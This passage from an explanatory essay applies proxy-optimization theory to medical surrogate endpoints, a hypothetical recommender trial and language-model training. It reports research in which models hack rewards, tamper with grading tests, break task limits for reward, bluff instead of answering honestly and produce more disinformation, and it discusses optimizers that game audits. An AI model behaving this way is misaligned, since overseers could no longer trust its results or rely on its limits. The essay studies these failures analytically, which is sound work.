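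The optimizer must be maximizing. A site might cut its fact-checking budget out of habit whenever advertising rates rise, which would lower a, but never reconsider its articles when fact-checking gets cheaper, so m would not respond.

Both responses must also be measured over the same period. When the school with three choices cannot change its homework policy, each unit of t raises a by 0.21 and each unit of b raises m by 0.21. When it can, both effects are −0.21. The equality can also fail when several optimizers react to one another, because there is no single V whose slopes give everyone's choices.

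If interviewers audit even a small sample by measuring a, they can check whether cheaper books led to more reading and compare the two responses. If the responses clearly disagree, one of these conditions does not hold.

### Stand-ins and the surrogate paradox

Most organizations would probably do something simpler and check whether pressure raises a measurable stand-in for the unmeasured attribute *a*. Medical researchers have long used such stand-ins. They often cannot wait years to see who dies, so they measure a surrogate such as blood pressure or tumor size.

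Sometimes a surrogate measure works. Hsiao and colleagues recall that the US Food and Drug Administration approved the diabetes drug Jardiance for its effect on blood glucose, and that results two years later showed fewer cardiovascular deaths. The agency also approved aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, because it reduced plaque in the brain, but later results showed no effect on how patients fared, and the manufacturer withdrew the drug.

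A surrogate can also point in the wrong direction. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* describes a drug for ventricular arrhythmias, a type of irregular heartbeat. The drug won approval because it reduced arrhythmias, and patients with arrhythmias were more likely to die of heart disease. Follow-up trials found that it significantly increased the risk of cardiac death.

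*Criteria for surrogate end points*, published in 2007, named this the surrogate paradox: a treatment improves the surrogate, a better surrogate improves the outcome, and yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. Yin, Liu and colleagues (2016), in *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities*, reproduce a numerical case from that work. The figures are hypothetical, and the drug affects survival only through arrhythmias. There are two kinds of patient:

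| | Share of patients | Suppressed without drug | Suppressed with drug | Survival if not suppressed | Survival if suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 30% | 98% | 79% | 0% | 98% |
| Robust | 70% | 2% | 99% | 98% | 99% |

The drug raises the share of patients whose arrhythmia is suppressed from 31 to 93 percent. Suppression raises survival by 30 percentage points on average. But the drug lowers survival from 97.4 to 92.5 percent, because it suppresses arrhythmias in robust patients, who hardly benefit, and brings them back in some sensitive patients, who die of them.

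*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) sets out three conditions, credited to Parast and colleagues, that together exclude the paradox:

1. Patients with a better surrogate tend to have a better outcome, with the treatment and without it.
2. The treatment shifts the whole distribution of the surrogate upward. For any level, at least as many treated as untreated patients exceed it.
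3. Among patients with the same surrogate reading, treated patients do at least as well as untreated ones.

The proof takes two steps. Suppose first that the untreated patients had the surrogate readings of the treated ones, but the relation between reading and outcome stayed the same. Their readings would be higher, and higher readings go with better outcomes, so their outcomes would improve or stay the same. Now suppose that relation also changed to the one for treated patients. Outcomes at each reading would be at least as good as before, so the total outcome could not fall.

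In the example, the comparison at equal readings fails. Among patients whose arrhythmia persists, 97 percent survive without the drug and only 10 percent survive with it. Almost everyone in this group is robust without the drug, but 90 percent are sensitive with it, so a persistent arrhythmia is a much worse sign in patients who take the drug.

Yin and colleagues look instead at how strongly the surrogate affects the outcome. That effect must be positive and must also exceed a threshold, which they calculate from the surrogate in the new trial and earlier data on untreated patients. In the example, the threshold is 0.37 and the effect is 0.30, so the data cannot exclude harm. Their criterion is close to the best possible, because whenever it isn't met, some population that the treatment harms could have produced the same data.

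Here pressure is the treatment, a measurable stand-in is the surrogate, and the unmeasured attribute a is the outcome. Anyone can check whether pressure raises the stand-in, but the other two conditions involve a, so researchers can check them only in a study that measures it. Hsiao and colleagues stress that even conditions confirmed in one study protect the next study only if the relation between surrogate and outcome stays exactly the same, which they consider unlikely.

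Their remedy is to ask how far the relation between the stand-in and a, the unmeasured attribute, would have to shift to reverse the result. They generate many relations that differ from the old one by a limited amount, calculate the effect on the outcome under each, and see how often it is negative. Suppose that a equals the stand-in on average in an audited trial, and that pressure raises the stand-in from 2 to 2.5 in a later trial. The old relation predicts that a rises by 0.5. But a falls if, under high pressure, the same reading corresponds to an a that is more than 0.5 lower than before. How worrying that is depends on how much such relations have shifted in the past.

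### A recommender rewarded for watch time

For example, suppose a video platform ranks videos to increase watch time, m, and nobody measures its users' well-being, a. The optimizer is the ranking system together with the team that tunes it, since the team makes decisions about features such as autoplay and notifications. Its objective weighs watch time against other terms, such as complaints and running costs, and t is the weight on watch time. The test needs the other terms because if watch time were the whole objective, doubling its weight would change nothing.

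The platform could run the following trial:

1. Choose 40 regions and assign 20 of them at random to the present weight, t = 1, and the other 20 to t = 2. Retrain the system separately in each region.
2. In half of each group, chosen at random, give the team a free tool that flags videos likely to distress viewers. This makes well-being easier to protect, and nobody has to measure it.
3. Ask all users each day to rate how worthwhile their viewing was. These ratings are the stand-in.
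4. After six months, choose 500 users at random in each region for long interviews about their sleep, mood and friendships. Keep the ratings and the interviews out of the system's training data.

The platform assigns regions instead of individual users because video creators also respond to pressure. If half of a region's users had the high weight, the same creators would serve both halves, and the trial would miss any changes in the videos themselves.

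The number of regions then limits the precision. Suppose well-being is on a ten-point scale, with a standard deviation of 2 among users within a region and 0.2 among regional averages. With 500 interviews per region, the difference in average well-being between high-weight and low-weight regions has a standard error of 0.07. Ten times as many interviews would reduce it only to 0.064, while doubling the number of regions would reduce it to 0.05.

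Suppose the results, invented for illustration, are these:

| | Watch time (minutes a day) | Users' rating | Well-being in interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| t = 1, no tool | 50 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| t = 2, no tool | 60 | 6.3 | 5.7 |
| t = 1, tool | 47 | 6.3 | 6.4 |
| t = 2, tool | 56 | 6.5 | 6.2 |

In the interviews, the higher weight lowers well-being by 0.25 on average, about three and a half standard errors. The reciprocity test supports the same conclusion, because the tool lowers watch time by 3 minutes at the low weight and by 4 at the high one. Ratings rise with the weight, so the platform would have reached the wrong conclusion from ratings alone.

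The tool might have raised watch time instead. Distressing videos can be gripping, so a team could use the flags to find and promote them. The tool would then favor m directly, and the reciprocity test would give the wrong sign. The interviews would reveal the problem, because well-being would not rise in the regions with the tool.

The platform could also have worried about the ratings before the trial. VanderWeele (2013), in *Surrogate measures and consistent surrogates*, points out that a treatment can raise a surrogate that is strongly correlated with the outcome and still make the outcome worse, which is known as the surrogate paradox. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* lists three questions that VanderWeele proposed for judging the risk of this.

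One question is whether the treatment might harm the outcome directly rather than through the surrogate. For example, putting more weight on watch time could keep people up at night while they still rate the videos highly. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* makes the related point that if a drug's lethal side effects grow in proportion to its benefit through the surrogate, improving the surrogate may not improve survival. Here, the more users enjoy the videos, the more sleep they may lose.

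Another question is whether something else explains why the surrogate and the outcome go together. People in good spirits may rate videos highly and report high well-being, even if better videos don't improve their spirits. VanderWeele also asks whether the treatment might improve the surrogate for some people while the outcome depends on the surrogate for others, as in the arrhythmia example. Ratings might rise mainly among occasional viewers, while the videos affect the well-being of heavy viewers.

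A good average can hide harm to some users. *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (2017) shows that a treatment can leave some people worse off even if it worsens nobody's surrogate and improving the surrogate worsens nobody's outcome. This can happen only if the treatment harms some people directly, not through the surrogate. The platform should therefore compare interviews from groups likely to be vulnerable, such as teenagers or people who watch late at night, and choose those groups before it sees the results.

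### Where the checks can fail

The interviews cover sleep, mood and friendships, but not anything the platform forgot to ask about, such as how much users know about the news. Neth notes that the theorem that omitted attributes fall to their minimum values applies to every feature the proxy leaves out, which includes features nobody has thought of.

The reciprocity test helps a little. If a change favors several attributes equally, the response of m to it equals the response of their sum to t. The platform could give its team extra paid hours for anything that benefits users, without specifying which benefits, and see whether watch time rises or falls. This would cover attributes that the team knows about but the researchers do not. However, the test shows only the effect on the sum, so it can miss a fall in one attribute. If pressure raises mood by 0.3 and lowers knowledge by 0.2, the sum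 rises by 0.1, and watch time rises in the test even though knowledge falls.

An effect may also change sign at pressures beyond those tried, as it does for the payoff whose interaction reverses. The reciprocity test would detect the turning point only when the optimizer reached it, since at t = 15, slightly rewarding a no longer changes m. A test of the premise has the same limitation, because it covers only the values of m that have been tried.

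Time is a similar problem because, according to Neth, the theorem on omitted attributes describes only where optimization ends up, not how fast it gets there, unless we add assumptions about the route. A platform that plans to triple the weight should first do so in a few regions, and keep interviewing people there after the rest of the trial ends.

An audit can change what it measures if the optimizer can tell which 1 percent of users the interviewers will visit, because it could treat those users well and neglect the rest. If it gave the audited users an a of 2 and everyone else 0, the audit would find an average of 2, while the true average would be 0.02. Choosing the users at random after the six months are over prevents this, because by then the optimizer can no longer treat them differently.

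The optimizer may still respond to the chance of an audit, particularly if poor results lead to fines or bad publicity. The audit then works like a higher b for everyone. In the running example, a higher b raises a but does not change how far a falls under pressure, so the trial correctly measures the effect of pressure but overstates how much of a would remain once the audits stopped.

The stand-in causes more trouble if it becomes a target. Suppose the platform adds the ratings to the objective with a weight of 0.5 because they are linked to well-being. Let the rating be a + g, where g is whatever raises ratings without helping anyone, such as asking for the rating right after a funny video. Suppose producing g subtracts g²/4 from the objective. Before the change, producing g had no benefit for the optimizer, so it produced none and the rating equaled a. Now the best g is 1, and each unit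 of a adds an extra 0.5 to the objective.

If t stays at 1, a doubles from 0.67 to 1.33 and the rating rises to 2.33, so the change does some good, though less than it appears to. But the platform may feel safe enough to raise the weight on watch time as well. At t = 2.5, the rating is 1.33, twice its starting value, and a is 0.33, half its starting value. The comparison at equal readings has failed because a given rating now goes with an a that is 1 lower than before. The platform would need new interviews to detect this, because the old ones date from when nobody gained from a high rating.

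## What happens to unrewarded attributes when AI systems are trained harder on a measured reward?

The video platform's trial needed 40 regions and six months. A company that trains language models can run the same kind of trial on identical copies of one model, training each copy under a different amount of pressure and then scoring its replies for attributes that were not part of the reward.

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes replies to prompts, each reply receives a reward, and the training algorithm makes replies like those with the highest rewards more likely. The reward may come from a program that checks the reply, or from a reward model, a second model trained on comparisons between replies to predict which of two replies people would prefer. The average reward is m. More pressure to raise m can mean more training steps or a larger permitted distance from the starting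 model, usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities to replies. It can also mean a larger n in best-of-n sampling, which draws n replies and keeps the one with the highest reward, without changing the model.

### A score that rises and then falls

Reward models make mistakes, and optimizing hard against one can fill a model's replies with whatever exploits those mistakes. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judges would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to compare 100,000 pairs of replies, and trained smaller reward models on most of the comparisons. They then optimized replies against a small model's score, m, and tracked the large model's score, which they call the gold score.

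The small model's score kept climbing. The gold score climbed at first and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score is approximately

d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling, and

d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β depend on the size of the small reward model and on how much data it learned from. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times the distance of its peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data with n up to 1,000, then tested it successfully with n up to 60,000.

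If we treat the gold score as the unmeasured attribute a, its response to pressure changes sign, as in the example where the payoff's interaction reverses at m = 1.5. If Topkis's other conditions held, the gold score's rise means the measured and unmeasured goals are not substitutes everywhere in F, and its fall means they are not complements everywhere.

The gold score, however, rates the whole reply, so it is closer to U than to a, and a drop in it doesn't show which attribute got worse. Gao and colleagues mention answer length as a possible cause. If longer answers are usually better in the training data, a reward model may learn that longer is always better, and training against it will then lengthen answers past the point where extra length helps.

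The gold score also comes from a model, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments miss any gap between the labels and what people want. If the large and small reward models both overrate length, the gold score will keep rising while people become less satisfied, so people's satisfaction may peak before the gold score does.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in methods that train on preferences directly, without a reward model. The formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods, with GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score. Correcting the training objective for length did not remove the decline.

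Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how the peak depends on the amount of data. They used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge and drew up to 8,192 replies per prompt. As the number of comparisons M grew from 600 to 300,000, the highest gain in gold score followed a + b√(log M) (R² = 0.992), although log M fitted almost as well (0.990). In their theoretical model, the gain cannot grow faster than √(log M), so doubling it takes roughly M⁴ comparisons instead of M. More data therefore moves the turning point outward, but slowly, and they recommend letting the permitted KL divergence grow with log M.

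### Why more pressure can reverse the effect

Suppose training maximizes t times the average reward minus the KL divergence from the starting model. This has the familiar form F = t·m − C(m, a), where C is the smallest divergence at which the model can reach averages of m and a. The solution is known exactly. The trained model gives each reply its starting probability times e^(t × reward), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Differentiating the average of any attribute a with respect to t gives

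da/dt = average of (m × a) − (average of m) × (average of a),

which is the covariance of m and a across the trained model's replies to a prompt. So a rises with pressure as long as the replies with higher rewards also tend to have more of a. The covariance is symmetric, which is why a reward for a would move m by the same amount, as the reciprocity test requires.

The covariance can change sign because training changes the mix of replies. Suppose that initially 60 percent of a model's replies are plain (m = 0, a = 0), 39.9 percent are careful (m = 1, a = 1) and 0.1 percent are gimmicks that the reward model scores far too highly (m = 3, a = −1).

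| t | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average m | 0.40 | 0.67 | 1.05 | 1.93 | 2.75 |
| Average a | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.64 | −0.01 | −0.76 |
| Share of gimmicks | 0.1% | 1.2% | 10% | 48% | 88% |

The covariance is 0.24 at t = 0 and −0.24 at t = 2. Mild pressure mostly replaces plain replies with careful ones, while strong pressure replaces both with gimmicks. A sample of 300 replies from the starting model would probably contain no gimmicks, so it would not reveal this risk in advance.

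Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, base their definition of reward hacking on this pattern. They call a reward a proxy if it correlates with the true reward under some base policy, an ordinary way of behaving such as typical human driving. Reward hacking occurs if optimizing the proxy leaves the true reward lower than under the base policy. They tested five simulated tasks with a known true reward, training both on the proxy alone and with a penalty for departing from the base policy. The table gives the true reward, and the middle column uses the penalty that worked best.

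| Task | Base policy | Proxy with penalty | Proxy alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −1.15 | −57.38 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −10.24 | −29.57 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −47.6 | −599.0 |
| Chatbot replies | 16.37 | 16.94 | 9.16 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 9.17 | 2.35 |

In all five, limited pressure on the proxy improved the true reward, but unlimited pressure made it much worse. Laidlaw and colleagues needed the true reward to find the best penalty, so a developer who could not measure it might choose a penalty that is too weak or too strong.

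In the traffic task, m is average speed, the true reward is shorter journeys for everyone, and a weaker penalty means a higher t. The trained cars blocked the on-ramps, which let highway traffic flow freely but left the cars on the ramps stopped. Here the loss comes from a shared resource, since drivers on the ramp and the highway need the same road.

Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the gain in true reward. Let r be the correlation under the base policy, G the gain in the proxy, and χ² a measure of how far the new behavior has moved from the old. With rewards measured in standard deviations, the true reward rises by at least

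(G − √((1 − r²)·χ²))/r.

If r = 0.8, G = 1 and χ² = 1, the true reward rises by at least 0.5. If χ² = 4, the bound is −0.25, so a rise is no longer guaranteed. Measuring the true reward once, under the base policy, is enough to estimate r.

A developer has to repeat such checks as training goes on. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) describes a reward model that learned to predict an expert model's scores and was updated regularly. Each update brought its scores back into line with the expert's, but within 200 steps training had overoptimized against the updated version.

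### Forecasting what training will change

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, used the covariance to make predictions. They edited a reward model in eight ways, raising or lowering the reward for headers, list markers, closing summaries and lists of resources. For each edit, they used replies from before the new training to calculate the covariance between each feature of the replies and the change in reward. They fixed their forecasts before doing 54 training runs from six starting models, including runs with the unedited reward model as a control.

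After 200 steps, the covariance had predicted the direction of all 20 changes whose forecast had the same sign in every starting model. It explained 82 percent of the size of the changes in headers, list markers and length. These figures exclude two edits that made many replies reach the length limit.

Length is the most instructive feature because nobody meant to change its reward weight. A forecast that used only the new weights of the four edited features explained 7 percent of the change in length, while the covariance explained 84 percent. Reward models that gave more weight to headers also gave higher scores to the longer replies that contained them. In terms of the earlier reward t·(m + s·a), length had acquired a weight s by accident. Someone checking whether an attribute is unrewarded should therefore look at the scores replies receive, not at what the designer meant to reward.

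Forecasts of quality did not stay accurate for as long. Wang and colleagues also predicted how each edit would change the scores of two stronger reward models. Over steps 20 to 30, the predicted ranking of the edits agreed well with their ranking by gold reward (rank correlation 0.89) and by the gap between proxy and gold reward (0.94). By step 200, the correlation for the gap had fallen to −0.77. In a separate experiment, they recalculated the covariance at step 400, and in one setting it had changed sign after a price cut. The early response was a poor guide to the later one, as with the school that could adjust homework only once a year.

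### When neglecting an attribute pays

In the traffic task, the cars competed for space, but an attribute can also fall because having less of it directly earns more reward. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two language models, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts that win over an audience. The audience was twenty people with different personalities, all simulated by GPT-4o-mini, who chose between two versions of each text. The models trained on the winning versions, and one of the two training methods also taught them to predict the audience's comments. Here m is the share of contests won, a is truthfulness and restraint, and t has only two levels, before and after training.

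GPT-4o then checked the texts for misrepresentation, disinformation, populist rhetoric and encouragement of harmful behavior. The trained models produced more of these problems than the untrained models in 18 of 20 comparisons. With the training method that used comments, the share of Qwen's social media posts containing disinformation rose from 1.66 to 4.79 percent, while its win rate rose by 7.5 percentage points. Invented details probably make a post more engaging, so accuracy and engagement seem to interact directly in F as substitutes.

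Some of the other results are weaker than they sound. The abstract pairs a 6.3 percent gain in sales with a 14.0 percent rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The method that raised sales by 6.3 percent raised misrepresentation by 5.7 percent, from 2.28 to 2.41 percent of pitches. With the same method, Qwen's misrepresentation rose by 57 percent, from 0.91 to 1.43 percent, but that is only about five more pitches out of 1,024, and its sales hardly changed.

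In Llama's social media posts, by contrast, disinformation fell from 7.78 percent to 6.64 percent with one training method and 5.53 percent with the other, while the win rate rose by 2.4 to 2.8 points. Qwen started with much less disinformation and training increased it, so the two models' rates moved toward each other. The two tutors' reading hours also converged from opposite sides, on 4.5, but two models are too few to establish a common target.

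Another experiment separates a direct interaction from a shared resource. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) gave a model tasks with limits on what it was allowed to do, where breaking the limits could earn more reward. The model completed the task within its limits in 72.9 percent of attempts before training and 25.0 percent after training on task reward alone. When training also penalized violations, the rate rose to 91.7 percent, and the model got more permitted work done than before training. Useful work and compliance could therefore rise together, and compliance had fallen because breaking the rules earned more reward. Because the penalty made compliance part of the reward, the improvement does not show that an attribute can hold up without being rewarded.

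An attribute can also decline while the measured reward stays level. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes training a search agent on an F1 score, which gives partial credit for partly correct answers. The score held at 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8 to 19.9 percent. If near misses earn as much on average as a mixture of right and wrong answers, the reward favors neither, and Topkis's theorem gives little assurance that exact correctness won't fall.

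### When pressure improves an attribute

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, come close to switching complementarity on and off. Suppose a model has to say whether a computer program is correct. It gets reward b for answering "correct", which no test can prove, and r for answering "buggy" with an input that makes the program fail. On a buggy program, the false answer "correct" always gets b, while "buggy" gets p·r on average, where p is the probability that the model's input makes the program fail. Honesty, a, is the share of buggy programs that the model calls buggy, and pressure is the number of training steps.

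Most of the experiments used logic puzzles with the same structure, in which the honest answer needs a certificate that a program can check. Bottman and Oblomkov compared this checker with a lottery that gave reward r with probability equal to the model's initial success rate, so the two had the same expected reward at the start. Better certificates earn more under the checker, so skill and honesty are complements in the optimizer's payoff, whereas skill does not affect the reward for honesty under the lottery.

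In one set of runs, p started at 0.77 and p·r was 0.95 times b, so bluffing earned slightly more than honesty. Honesty fell at first under both rewards. All four models trained with the checker then recovered and ended up honest on 68 to 85 percent of the puzzles, while all four trained with the lottery collapsed into bluffing. At these payoffs, honesty earns more than bluffing once p passes about 0.81, and the models trained with the checker could improve their success rate that far. Someone who stopped the checker runs early would have been too pessimistic about honesty.

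Complementarity gave only limited protection on harder puzzles when p·r was 0.92 times b. All models trained with the checker stayed more honest than those trained with the lottery, but none recovered within 160 steps because bluffs had crowded out honest attempts before the models could improve enough.

Rewarding agreement can improve accuracy for a similar reason. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) rewarded models for giving the most common answer among their own samples, without checking whether it was right. Agreement is m and correctness is a. A model specialized in mathematics improved. A general model improved on science questions at first, but collapsed after 500 steps, converging on a single output. One likely explanation is that majority voting strengthens whichever answer is already most common, which helps only if that answer is usually right.

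Improving the measure can also help. Wang and colleagues tried three better reward models in place of their original, and the gold score rose each time. But this changes what m measures, so it does not show the effect of training harder on the old measure.

### Side effects of generalization

A language model uses the same parameters for every task, so training on one task can change its behavior on another that was not rewarded. Bottman and Oblomkov saw this when they rewarded honesty too strongly. When p·r was three times b, two models that judged real programs called only 45 and 52 percent of the correct ones correct. Training on buggy programs had made the models more likely to call any program buggy.

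*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and Tafveez, 2026) introduces a task in which a model can either solve a mathematical puzzle or tamper with the test that grades it. Passing the test is the measured goal m, and solving the puzzle correctly is the unrewarded attribute a. When as little as 1 percent of the examples in an earlier stage of training showed tampering, the models learned to tamper, and the behavior resurfaced during reinforcement learning. Further training amplified it and spread it beyond the original task. Tampering is rewarded in the original task, which is a direct interaction, but its spread to other tasks is a side effect of generalization.

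The effects can reach behavior that has little to do with the task. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) found that models that learned to exploit flawed rewards also did worse on separate tests for misaligned behavior. Using training tasks that were hard to exploit reduced the problem, and so did inoculation prompting, in which the training instructions permit the exploit. Training the models beforehand on invented documents to stop the behavior from spreading did not work.

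As with homework in the school example, an analyst can use Topkis's theorem to predict how training affects other tasks only by including those tasks among the optimizer's choices. It is easier to score the model on them before and after training.

### The objection that trained models are not maximizers

Topkis's theorem describes best choices, and training may not find them. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that the Objective Satisfaction Assumption, the belief that a trained model satisfies its objective, is almost surely false. A model of limited size may be unable to represent the best behavior. Its training data are only a sample of the situations it will meet, and training stops before it finds the best settings for the model. We might then learn nothing about AI systems from a theorem about maximizers.

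If the errors are small, the theorem survives in a weaker form. Suppose each choice earns within ε of the best available payoff, and the cross-partial of F is a positive constant c. If m rises by Δm and a falls by Δa, the supermodular surplus of the two choices is c·Δm·Δa. In the proof of Topkis's theorem, the chain of inequalities began and ended at 0. It now begins at −ε and ends at ε, so

c·Δm·Δa ≤ 2ε.

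With c = 0.5, Δm = 1.33 and ε = 0.1, a can fall by at most 0.3. Stronger complementarity or a larger rise in m tightens this limit.

The errors in real training are often not small. After 200 steps in Wang and colleagues' experiments, the features had moved only about a quarter as far as full optimization implies. The predicted directions were still right, because even a single training step changes each attribute in proportion to its covariance with the reward. The covariance therefore predicts the direction of change both early in training and at the end, as long as its sign does not change in between.

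When Wang and colleagues raised the reward for formatting and trained for longer, the effect leveled off below the predicted maximum. The training algorithm seemed to add its own penalty for moving away from the starting model. With the usual setting, the effective pressure t was about 87 instead of 200. Such a model still maximizes something, but at a lower t than the developer chose, so the theorem could apply to it. The same adjustment did not describe what happened when they cut the reward for formatting.

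Bottman and Oblomkov's results are harder to reconcile with maximization. Apart from ties, an exact maximizer's best choice depends on the current reward, not past ones. On the harder puzzles, models trained from the start with p·r at 0.92 times b were 20 to 47 percent honest by the end. Models that first trained under a more generous reward and then switched to the same payoffs stayed at least 67 percent honest. The generous phase raised their success rate, and they kept attempting honest answers after the reward was cut. A test that compares two levels of pressure therefore has to start both copies from the same model and raise the pressure the way the developer intends to.
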